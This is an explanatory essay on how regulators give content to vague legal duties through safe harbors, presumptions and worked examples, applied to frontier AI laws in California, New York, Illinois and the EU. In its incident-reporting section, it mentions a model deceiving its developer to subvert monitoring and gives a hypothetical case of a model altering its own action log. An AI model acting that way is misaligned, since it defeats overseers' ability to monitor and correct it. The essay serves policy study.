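# Regulator examples, safe harbors and guidance for vague AI safety duties

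## How regulators give content to a vague legal duty

Legislatures often write legal duties in general words. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, and several recent laws require developers of the most capable AI models to take reasonable or appropriate measures against severe harm. A court often decides what such words require in a particular case, after something has gone wrong. A regulator, the public body that enforces the law, can also answer part of that question beforehand. It has several tools for this, which differ in how much they settle and how binding they are.

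A standard is a legal duty stated in general words, such as "reasonable care". A court or regulator decides what the standard requires when applying it to a case. A rule is a legal duty whose content the lawmaker sets in advance, such as a numerical limit.

### One road, several provisions

Suppose a road's only traffic law were "drive with reasonable care". Driving at 60 mph may be careful on a dry, empty afternoon and careless in fog. The driver has to judge, and later a police officer and perhaps a court will judge again. If the legislature replaced this law with a rule, "do not exceed 55 mph", a driver doing 56 on a clear day would break it, while a driver doing 54 in fog would not.

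Montana was for some years the only American state with no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and light trucks. Its law instead used a vague standard, that drivers go no faster than was "reasonable and prudent". Rudy Stanko appealed his conviction for breaking that law, and the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed it by four votes to three because the statute was too vague to satisfy the due process clause of the state constitution. *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, in Truck News, reports that the majority held that the phrase gave drivers no fair notice of what speed would be a violation, and that the state's attorney general went to the legislature for fixed numbers. The case shows that leaving a standard entirely open carries a legal risk as well as a practical one, though it concerned speeding penalties under one state's constitution and does not mean that every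 duty of reasonable care is invalid.

Between leaving the standard alone and replacing it, a lawmaker can add to it. Suppose the law of the imaginary road keeps its duty of reasonable care and adds that anyone driving under 25 mph always counts as careful. That addition is a safe harbor: a provision that treats specified conduct as compliant without making other conduct unlawful. The driver doing 40 has broken nothing yet. A court would simply ask, as before, whether 40 was reasonable. Susan Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, stresses this silence about everything outside the boundary. Morse, a law professor who spent eight years as a tax lawyer, gives E-Verify as an everyday case in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025). More than a million US employers a year use this federal database to check whether a new employee may legally work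 in the country. An employer who checked faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. But a worker whom the database misses, perhaps because of a misspelled name, may still be eligible, and can prove it with a green card. (People do tend to treat the edge of a safe harbor as though it were the edge of the law, which is a problem of its own.)

A second provision could say that anyone driving over 90 mph always counts as reckless. Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, called this mirror image of a safe harbor a "sure shipwreck". It treats specified conduct as a violation and leaves all other conduct to be judged under the standard. With both provisions in force, a driver below 25 mph is safe from liability, a driver above 90 mph is liable, and the reasonable care standard still applies at speeds in between.

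A number alone does not show whether a lawmaker has written a safe harbor or what Morse calls a sure shipwreck, a rule identifying conduct that definitely violates the duty. One federal traffic regulation, *Speeding or reckless driving* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a "reasonable and prudent" speed on a government site and also sets a 25 mph limit there. A driver going 20 mph past a special hazard can still violate the regulation, so the limit is not a safe harbor. Montana's later statute, *Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated, similarly caps daytime speed at 70 mph on ordinary highways outside towns, but drivers below the cap must still go no faster than is reasonable and prudent. The state kept its old standard and made driving above the cap a sure shipwreck.

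A rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that stands until the other side disproves it, is softer than either device. California uses two of them for speeding. Its "basic speed law", which Los Angeles County Public Works quotes in *Speed Limits*, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. Most highways also have a flat maximum of 65 mph, but for many lower limits, California's *Vehicle Code section 22351* only shifts the burden of proof. A speed within the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it violated the basic speed law, and a speed above the limit is unlawful unless the driver shows with competent evidence that it was reasonable at that time and place. A driver doing 24 mph through dense fog beside a school would win under the imaginary safe harbor, but under a presumption set at the same 25 mph, the prosecutor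 could still prove that 24 mph was careless, and probably would.

A worked example has no boundary at all. It is a short set of facts that a regulator publishes with its conclusion on how the law applies to them. For the imaginary road one might run:

> A drives at 45 mph on a dry two-lane road at noon in August. The road passes a school, which is closed for the summer. Visibility is good and A sees no pedestrians. A has taken reasonable care.

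This settles A's case, but it does not declare 45 mph careful in general, and a driver who meets children at the gate in September cannot rely on it. That driver can still compare the two situations. The closed school and the good visibility evidently mattered, since the regulator mentioned them. In *Regulating by Example*, Morse and Leigh Osofsky (2018) argue that readers should treat such examples as lawyers treat decided cases, reasoning by analogy from the facts given to the facts at hand. Two careful readers may draw the analogy differently, whereas a driver under a 25 mph safe harbor can check compliance with a speedometer.

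### What it costs to decide in advance

Whether lawmakers should define a duty's content early or leave it for later depends partly on cost. Louis Kaplow analysed the choice that way in 1992 and again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), which distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law receives its content before or after people act. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

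To write the list, the government has to study the substances and choose thresholds, but it pays for that only once. Under the standard it skips the study, but then every firm must work out what a court would think, perhaps with its own chemists and lawyers, and every court must investigate what the list would have settled. These costs recur each time anyone applies the duty. Kaplow therefore concludes that rules suit conduct that recurs often in much the same form, and that standards suit conduct so varied that any one scenario is rare. Dry cleaners are small and numerous, so they should have a list of permitted ways to dispose of their fluids. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, writing the list may cost more than it saves.

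Let *F* be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, *s* the amount saved each time someone applies the rule, and *n* the number of times people apply it before it goes out of date. The rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a standard costs $100,000 to write and a rule costs $2 million, so that *F* is $1.9 million. Applying the standard once costs $1,000 in advice and enforcement, and applying the rule once costs $100. If the duty comes up 10,000 times a year, the rule saves $9 million a year and pays for itself within three months. If the duty falls on ten frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and each applies it once a year, the rule saves $9,000 a year and takes more than two centuries to pay for itself.

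That second conclusion is premature, because working out what "reasonable" means for a frontier model costs far more than $1,000. Suppose each developer spends $500,000 a year on this under a standard and would spend $100,000 under a rule. The rule would then pay for itself in under six months, even with only ten developers. But this assumes that one rule fits all ten. If their models and methods differ so much that the regulator needs a separate $2 million study for each, the rule costs $20 million and takes about five years to pay for itself.

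| Invented case | Cost to write the rule | First-year total, standard | First-year total, rule | Rule pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 applications, $1,000 each under the standard and $100 under the rule | $2m | $10.1m | $3.0m | about 11 weeks |
| 10 developers, same unit costs | $2m | $0.11m | $2.0m | about 211 years |
| 10 developers, $500,000 each under the standard and $100,000 under the rule | $2m | $5.1m | $3.0m | under 6 months |
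| 10 developers with unlike systems, same unit costs as the row above | $20m | $5.1m | $21.0m | about 5 years |

A small number of regulated firms therefore does not settle whether a rule is worth writing. Much also depends on how alike the firms are and whether the rule would still make sense at the break-even date. In the last row, a rule that became outdated after two years would have saved $8 million, less than the extra outlay of $19.9 million. The number of firms can also mislead because, as Kaplow points out, what matters is how often people must work out what the law requires, which may be very often even where lawsuits are few. A developer that must ask whether its precautions are reasonable at every model release, and at every large change to a released model, applies the duty many times a year.

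Kaplow also expects people to obey a rule more closely than a standard, because a rule is easier to learn than a standard is to predict. Fewer people would give up harmless activities out of caution, and fewer would go ahead with harmful ones hoping a court will allow them. Where a violation could be catastrophic, the benefit of a clear rule preventing one may outweigh every figure in the table. But a clear rule that permits dangerous conduct could do as much damage.

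Waiting also has value because a lawmaker may learn more in the meantime, but Kaplow thinks people overrate this benefit. A court that waits for a dispute learns about that one dispute, whereas a regulator could commission a study immediately and revise its rule when new facts come in. Tax codes, for example, are detailed and change constantly. Kaplow makes an exception for tax evasion and other fraud, where precision in advance helps people get around the law.

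The comparison also explains why a regulator would want something between a rule and a standard. To draft a full traffic code for the imaginary road, it would have to decide about fog, ice, schools and tractors. The 25 mph safe harbor requires it to decide only about slow driving, which is easy, and leaves the hard cases for later. A worked example requires it to decide only about driving on a single afternoon. Emily Cauble's *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (2014) compares safe harbors with both rules and standards, and classes both safe harbors and presumptions as hybrids of the two.

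### From statute to letter

What a provision does is separate from the kind of document that contains it. In the United States, these documents can be ranked roughly from most to least formal.

The statute, which the legislature enacts, ranks highest. The legislative rule ranks below it. This is a regulation that binds like a statute because the agency had delegated power and followed the required procedure, usually notice and comment. In notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, receives public comments and answers them before adopting the rule. Despite its name, a legislative rule need not be a "rule" in the sense of a requirement fixed in advance. For example, the first paragraph of the federal traffic regulation with the 25 mph limit is a reasonable-and-prudent standard.

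Guidance is a regulator's published view of what the law means or how the regulator will enforce it. It is less formal than a binding rule and is issued without the procedure such rules require. Bulletins, manuals and answers to frequently asked questions can all be guidance. The least formal option is a letter in which the regulator answers one firm's question about one set of facts. A letter may be the fastest way to get an answer, but it covers the fewest people.

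Any of the devices from the imaginary road can appear at more than one of these levels. Congress put a section titled "Safe Harbors" in a 1998 children's privacy statute. The Texas Education Agency did something comparable in 2004 just by telling school districts that enrolling up to 8.5% of students in special education would not raise an audit flag. Worked examples often appear in legislative rules, and Morse and Osofsky argue that such examples should count as law just as much as the surrounding text does, but courts are divided on this.

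A regulator that moves down the scale gains speed but gives up formal authority. It is less clear how much practical authority it gives up. On Kaplow's account, a law is rule-like to the extent that people can tell beforehand how it will apply, whatever its wording. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study of hazardous chemicals, the study works almost like an enacted list of banned chemicals. An enforcement agency's public statements can have some of the same effect.

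The term "safe harbor" began as informal legal language. Ross Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, traced it through the reports of US federal courts and found that for well over a century judges used it only to mean shelter for ships. They began using it as a metaphor in the 1950s. In a 1959 wage case, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to protect an employer who had relied on a lawyer's advice, remarking that such reliance was not "a safe harbor in every storm". By 1963 the Second Circuit was using the term in its modern sense, referring to "the so-called 'safe harbors'" in a section of the tax code.

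Congress still seldom uses the label "safe harbor". Davies guesses that this is because legislatures write the broad duty and leave judges and agencies to specify which conduct is safe under it. He also warns that the dictionary definition, any provision that protects someone from liability, is so broad that it could cover thousands of ordinary laws. The narrower sense, in which a safe harbor supplements a vague standard without replacing it, is the useful one for AI safety duties.

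There are four competing views on what a regulator should do with a vague legal duty. The first is that it should publish safe harbors, so that developers know in advance that certain precautions are enough. The second is that it should publish worked examples, deciding sample cases that developers can reason from. The third is that it should leave the standard open and trust courts and regulators to apply it as facts emerge. The fourth is that severe risks call for binding rules, with the required precautions written down before anyone builds the system.

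## Which AI safety duties are vague and who may define them

Each of these four views assumes a vague duty and an official with the power to add to it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same developers. These laws differ in where their vague words appear and who may define them.

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of its text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed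 broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which is much closer to California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or S.B. 315, takes effect on the same day, but its central duties start a year later.

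The three state acts use fixed numbers to define whom they cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained one or started to, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only large ones must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face those penalties.

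| Law | Who has the main duty | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Some words left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation | "discovering", "substantially modified", "loss of control" |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California, but with a framework "in detail" and incident reports within 72 hours; register with the state | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | "in detail", "reasonable belief", "substantially modified" |
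| Illinois S.B. 315 | Large frontier developers | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; register with the state; undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | "reasonable belief", "substantially complied", "best practices" |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; summarise the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | "good understanding", "sufficiently detailed" |
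| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | As for Article 53 | "state of the art", "adequate", "without undue delay" |

### Where the vague words are

None of the three state acts requires developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The phrase "reasonable precaution" appears in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but only in the legislative findings, which explain why the legislature acted and impose no duties. The sections that impose duties mostly require documents. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations and the risks of using its own models internally, and must then do what it has written.

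The developer thus writes its own main duty, and the acts barely specify how much that duty must contain. Suppose a framework's whole passage on mitigations read, "We apply safeguards in proportion to the risks we find." A developer could hardly break that promise. California's attorney general could still argue that the framework is not the "compliant document" that SB 53 requires. The argument would be easier to make in New York, where the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

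Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a standard in the ordinary sense, because it regulates the precautions themselves. A provider must mitigate systemic risks and give the model an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of casualties, whereas the state acts define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the state definition also uses vague terms. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without "meaningful human oversight", or from the model's evasion of human control.

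Incident reporting is the duty most likely to make a developer interpret a vague word on a particular day. The state acts list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, so a developer whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen has nothing to report under that heading until someone is hurt. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

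California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. In a hypothetical case, an engineer notices on day 1 that a model doing internal coding work has altered the log of its own actions. On day 4 a colleague concludes that the alteration was no accident. On day 18 a review committee decides that the episode materially raised catastrophic risk. The report is due on day 16, 19 or 33, depending on which day counts as the discovery.

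New York and Illinois have narrowed the question by starting the 72 hours when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In this case, that could put the deadline on day 7. In New York, the 72 hours also start if the developer determines that an incident occurred, but a slow committee cannot delay the report once the developer has sufficient facts. The developer could still argue that on day 4 it had reason to believe there was deception but not that the risk had increased, so the 72 hours began on day 18. A regulator could settle much of this by publishing one worked example.

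Two other terms determine when a developer must publish a report on a model. It must do so when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The acts define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, but exclude access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. A developer that gives 200 business customers early access and asks for feedback can call this evaluation, even if the customers are already using the model for their daily work.

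The legislatures let developers define "substantially modified." Each framework must explain how the developer determines that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A developer could set a high threshold, but it faces a penalty for ignoring that threshold and must publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change to the framework.

SB 53 even defines one term in two ways. For incident reporting, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the act's whistleblower protections, property damage is enough. Those protections also cover general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold if the employer is a frontier developer.

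Developers also remain subject to a general duty of reasonable care. All three acts state that their duties are in addition to those under other law, which includes negligence law. The acts leave their enforcement to the state, but a person injured by an AI system could still sue for negligence, and the court would then consider whether the developer had been careful enough. Evidence that the developer published a framework and followed it might help its defense, but nothing in the acts makes doing so a safe harbor.

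### Who may define them

SB 53 gives no official a general power to define its terms. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology studies the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and sends the legislature recommended changes. These three terms are already among the clearest in the act, and the department's task does not extend to others, such as "discovering" and "substantially modified". The department must aim for definitions that a company can apply before it begins training and that outsiders can verify.

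The attorney general can influence how those words are interpreted by choosing which cases to bring, and could publish an informal view of what they mean, but the courts would have the final say. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has less influence than its position might suggest. Its reporting form must ask why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, so each report will include the developer's short interpretation of the law. Over several years, these could become a useful record of how developers interpret the law. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual report to the legislature will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

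The emergency office has one real rulemaking power. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal document instead counts as compliant as long as it does so.

This resembles a safe harbor, except that a developer that chooses to make the declaration can no longer rely on meeting the state's own requirements. Until the developer withdraws the declaration, SB 53 treats any failure to meet the federal document as a violation. New York has copied the arrangement and also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

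New York's officials have much more power. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and authorises it to adopt regulations implementing the act "as needed". The office could probably define "substantially modified" by regulation, or specify whose knowledge inside a company starts the 72 hours. It could not lower the revenue threshold, because the legislature set it. The act also invites the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements, for example on what a developer must disclose after an incident.

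The office probably could not go further and demand particular precautions. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports Hochul's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but a mandatory shutdown mechanism is neither a report nor a publication. A developer challenging such a regulation would argue that the act requires it to describe its mitigations but does not specify which ones to have. The office would answer that it was implementing the framework requirement. The developer seems to have the stronger argument, and a new statute would be a safer basis for requiring a kill switch. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second bill under discussion that would give regulators more authority over how companies develop models and require audits by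 state-licensed auditors.

The New York office, known as DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026. On November 10 it opened an online portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York therefore has two bodies whose reading of the act matters. DIGIT can write regulations and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties of up to $3 million.

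Illinois took a third route by giving its emergency management agency no general power to issue regulations under its act. The agency receives reports, prescribes the registration form and recommends amendments, while private auditors will do much of the interpreting. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

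From 2028 an auditor must judge whether each large developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency requirements, and must explain any material deviation. The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but this phrase comes from an older profession and its meaning for AI safety still has to be worked out. An auditor's view does not bind the attorney general or a court. But the developer must publish the report with any necessary redactions, so other developers can see how auditors interpret the act. California's incident reports don't give developers similar guidance because they are confidential. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which may favour lenient interpretations even though the act forbids making payment depend on the result.

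Illinois also has the broadest version of the federal substitute. A developer that follows a designated federal document counts as complying with the entire act, and the agency designates these documents on its website instead of by regulation. To qualify, a document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. This part of the act will have little effect until Congress or a federal agency produces such a document.

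In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, holds most of the power to add detail to these articles and also enforces them. It may change the AI Act's computing threshold by delegated act, which is binding legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. For words such as "adequate" it relies on softer instruments, namely guidelines and a code of practice that independent experts drafted with industry. The American statutes do not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

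### Should officials settle the terms early?

Justin Curl, then a law student advising New Mexico's attorney general on technology, argued in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) that California's officials should do the same kind of work without waiting for disputes. Otherwise, Curl writes, companies guess at what the law requires, prosecutors and private plaintiffs sue, courts disagree, and some clarity emerges after years of litigation. Early definitions would help companies that want to comply and give judges a standard to measure conduct against.

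Curl's main example from SB 53 concerns companies that adapt an existing model. Airbnb, a holiday-rental company, extensively uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. If Airbnb adjusts Qwen for customer service and the law counts the computing Alibaba used to train it, Airbnb might become a frontier developer. If the law ignores the original computing, a company could offer a model of nearly frontier ability with little oversight. Developers often do not disclose how much computing they used, so Airbnb and the state may both be unable to calculate the total. Curl proposes counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

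The text of SB 53 may already protect Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. On a natural reading, Airbnb has not used Alibaba's computing. But a lawyer could argue the opposite, because the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with later adjustments. This ambiguity supports Curl's wider point, since one published paragraph from an official would save every company in Airbnb's position from needing a legal opinion.

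It is less clear which official could write that paragraph. Curl assigns the job to the Department of Technology, which he believes can update the definition, but under the act the department can only recommend that the legislature update it. A recommendation might still persuade companies and courts, but it would not protect anyone who relied on it.

Curl discusses "reasonable measures" in a different California statute, SB 243, which requires makers of companion chatbots to take such measures to keep their products from producing sexually explicit material for minors. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what the industry already does. Curl infers that companies have little reason to exceed common practice, because together they set the standard a court will apply to them. He wants the Office of Suicide Prevention, which oversees the statute, to publish guidance on acceptable error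 rates and on how well a chatbot should resist attempts to get around its safeguards. He thinks the guidance should tolerate some wrongly blocked requests to reduce the amount of harmful material that gets through. Companies have the opposite incentive, because users complain about refusals and a minor who asked for explicit material is unlikely to report receiving it.

The argument also applies to catastrophic risk, though less fully. A handful of developers make frontier models, so "industry practice" could mean the habits of three or four competitors, and a court would have even less to compare them with. However, while an official can measure how often a chatbot produces explicit text for a test account, nobody can measure how often a safeguard fails to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Guidance on catastrophic risk would have to address the quality of a developer's tests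 and decisions, which is harder to reduce to an error rate.

California came close to having such guidance. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk that their models would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The state's Government Operations Agency would have published advisory guidance on preventing those risks. Developers would have had to consider it but could have chosen other precautions and defended them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 has neither a vague duty of this kind nor an official assigned to explain one.

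New York's first RAISE text had a similar duty. It required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. The 2026 replacement removed both provisions, and with them the law's vaguest duty, but gave the new office broad power to write regulations explaining the law.

### The federal proposals

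Congress may bring the vague duties back. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce, establish evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. Under all three, much would depend on what the regulator considered dangerous.

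The two bills differ in how developers would learn what safety requires. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have to infer the government's expectations from its evaluations and from any model it blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator would then define adequate safety one application at a time, much as an agency does when it answers letters from individual firms. The first applicant would have little guidance, and later ones would have more only if the regulator published its reasons.

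The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would divide the work of defining vague duties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could assess a developer's precautions while it was still building a model. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so courts would have to decide what counts as unintended. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but someone would first have to choose how to measure that growth. Most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

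Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a narrower bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A judge, rather than a regulator, would decide how near and how likely a catastrophe had to be, probably quickly and without precedents. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Broad wording could displace the state duties before New York's office had written its first regulation under them.

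## The case for safe harbors

Supporters of safe harbors argue that developers who cannot tell which precautions a court will accept pay lawyers to build a record for a trial that may never happen. These developers also have little reason to buy an expensive safeguard that a court might ignore. If a regulator announces that certain precautions suffice, developers can spend the money on those precautions instead.

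Companies seem willing to pay for this kind of certainty. Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) cites a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three-quarters said they would support paying more tax in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Whether such certainty is also good for everyone else depends on what the regulator asks for in return.

### Six choices, worked through for model weights

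Suppose a statute requires developers to take "reasonable measures" to protect model weights from theft, and a regulator wants to add a safe harbor. (The harbor and its numbers are invented.)

The regulator first has to specify what conduct qualifies for the safe harbor. Asking for "strong access controls" would only replace one vague phrase with another. The regulator could instead require three measures: the developer must encrypt the weights, two employees must approve every copy, and the servers must limit outgoing data so that removing all the weights would take at least 30 days. For 2,000 gigabytes of weights, this means a cap of about 67 gigabytes a day. The regulator should set the limit in days rather than gigabytes, because under the same cap someone could remove a later 500-gigabyte model in under eight days.

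The regulator also has to decide what proof to accept. A written security policy doesn't show that anyone follows it. The regulator could ask for a year of access logs and an annual test in which outsiders try to copy out a dummy file of the same size. These would be much better evidence than a policy, but much more expensive to produce.

Someone must then judge the evidence. If developers certify themselves, they get protection easily and immediately, but the first real inspection may come after a theft. Government inspectors would be more independent, but the agency would need to hire people who know the subject. Suppose the regulator chooses private auditors, whom it assigns and the developer pays.

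The legal effect matters most when something goes wrong despite the certificate. Suppose a criminal group bribes both approving employees and steals the weights. If the harbor grants immunity, the developer wins once it shows that it met the conditions. If the harbor creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, an injured person could still win by proving that the head of security ignored a warning about one of the two employees. Under an enforcement policy, the attorney general promises not to sue certified developers, but others still could. Here the legislature might grant immunity from state penalties and only a presumption in private lawsuits.

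The harbor covers only theft. Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a water utility. The utility has to overcome the presumption if it argues that the developer guarded the weights carelessly, but not if it argues that the developer should never have trained the model on attack methods. The developer must still report the theft on time.

Finally, the harbor needs an end date, or a developer could still be citing 2026 precautions in 2032. It could lapse after two years unless the regulator renews it, and the regulator could withdraw it on 90 days' notice if somebody finds a way around the data cap. A developer that met the conditions while they were in force would keep its protection for that period, because otherwise few developers would rely on the harbor.

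These choices depend on one another. A regulator that accepts self-certification has good reason to offer a presumption at most, while one that sends in testers every year can reasonably offer stronger protection.

### Kickbacks in health care

American health regulators have used safe harbors since 1991. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay or receive anything of value to induce business that a federal health program, such as Medicare, pays for. Read literally, this could cover a hospital that pays a cardiologist to run its heart unit, since the cardiologist also sends it patients. So in 1987 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list payment practices that would not be offenses, and the department's Office of Inspector General has added to the list since.

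The safe harbor for service contracts is typical. To qualify, a hospital and a cardiologist must sign a written agreement that describes the services and lasts at least a year. They must agree in advance on how the pay will be calculated. The pay must be at fair market value and must not reflect how many patients the cardiologist refers.

Suppose the hospital pays the market rate for real work, but the contract runs for only eight months. The contract falls outside the harbor, so a prosecutor could bring a case, but would have to show that somebody meant to pay for referrals, which would be difficult here. Parties who want more certainty can ask the Inspector General for an advisory opinion on their arrangement.

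The Inspector General also describes bad cases in special fraud alerts. A 2020 alert covered speaker programs, in which drug and device companies pay doctors to give talks to other doctors. It listed suspicious features, including talks with little new information, expensive meals with alcohol, and the same people attending the same talk repeatedly. An alert is weaker than what Morse calls a sure shipwreck, because the conduct it describes is not automatically illegal, but companies still learn from it what conduct prosecutors are looking for.

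Under the statute, some conduct is protected, some is suspect, and conduct in between is judged case by case. Each company decides for itself, without certification, whether it fits a harbor, and bears the risk of being wrong. A harbor protects it only under this statute. Payments to doctors are familiar and leave records, which is an advantage an AI regulator would mostly lack. Among AI precautions, protecting model weights probably comes closest, because companies have guarded valuable files for decades.

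### What a clearer line does to a company's choices

Raskolnikov, who teaches tax law at Columbia, models how companies behave when the law is vague. A company gains a benefit *b* if the authorities accept its conduct as lawful. Compliance effort *x* costs *C*(*x*) and has probability *F*(*x*) of being enough. The company chooses the *x* that maximizes *bF*(*x*) − *C*(*x*).

One of his examples is a company that can sell a business tax-free, saving $100 million, if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Nobody knows what percentage that is. The company's lawyers think the most likely threshold is 60% and that it is probably between 50% and 70%. Raising the share transferred from 20% to 30% therefore hardly improves the company's chances, while raising it from 55% to 65% improves them a great deal.

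Raskolnikov then simulated the law becoming gradually clearer while the most likely threshold stayed at 50%. With high uncertainty, the company chose an effort of 58% and had a 70% chance of complying. With medium uncertainty, it chose 60% and had an 84% chance. With low uncertainty, it no longer needed a wide margin for error, so it cut its effort to 55%, yet its chance of complying rose to 98%.

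Raskolnikov found the same pattern in simulations that John Calfee and Richard Craswell had published in the 1980s. In their work, *x* stands for an activity such as driving speed, so a higher *x* is more dangerous, whereas in his model it is safer. The best speed for society is 500 in their units. Courts apply a limit that averages 500 but varies from case to case, and the standard deviation measures how much.

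| Standard deviation of the legal limit | Speed the driver chooses (ideal: 500) | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 476 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 407 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 626 | 0.45 |

As the law becomes clearer, the probability of compliance rises steadily, but the driver's conduct does not always improve. At a standard deviation of 400, the driver goes at exactly the ideal speed, though a court is as likely as not to find a violation. When the standard deviation falls to 100, the probability of compliance rises to 0.82, but the driver slows to 407, which is slower than ideal and wastes time. Calfee and Craswell would call this a change for the worse, even though compliance is more likely.

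Higher compliance therefore does not necessarily increase welfare, and Raskolnikov does not argue that it does. He measures compliance because nobody knows the ideal figure for most legal duties, including the share of assets a company should transfer. The problem is at least as bad for AI safety, where almost every developer might comply with a clear standard set at the wrong level.

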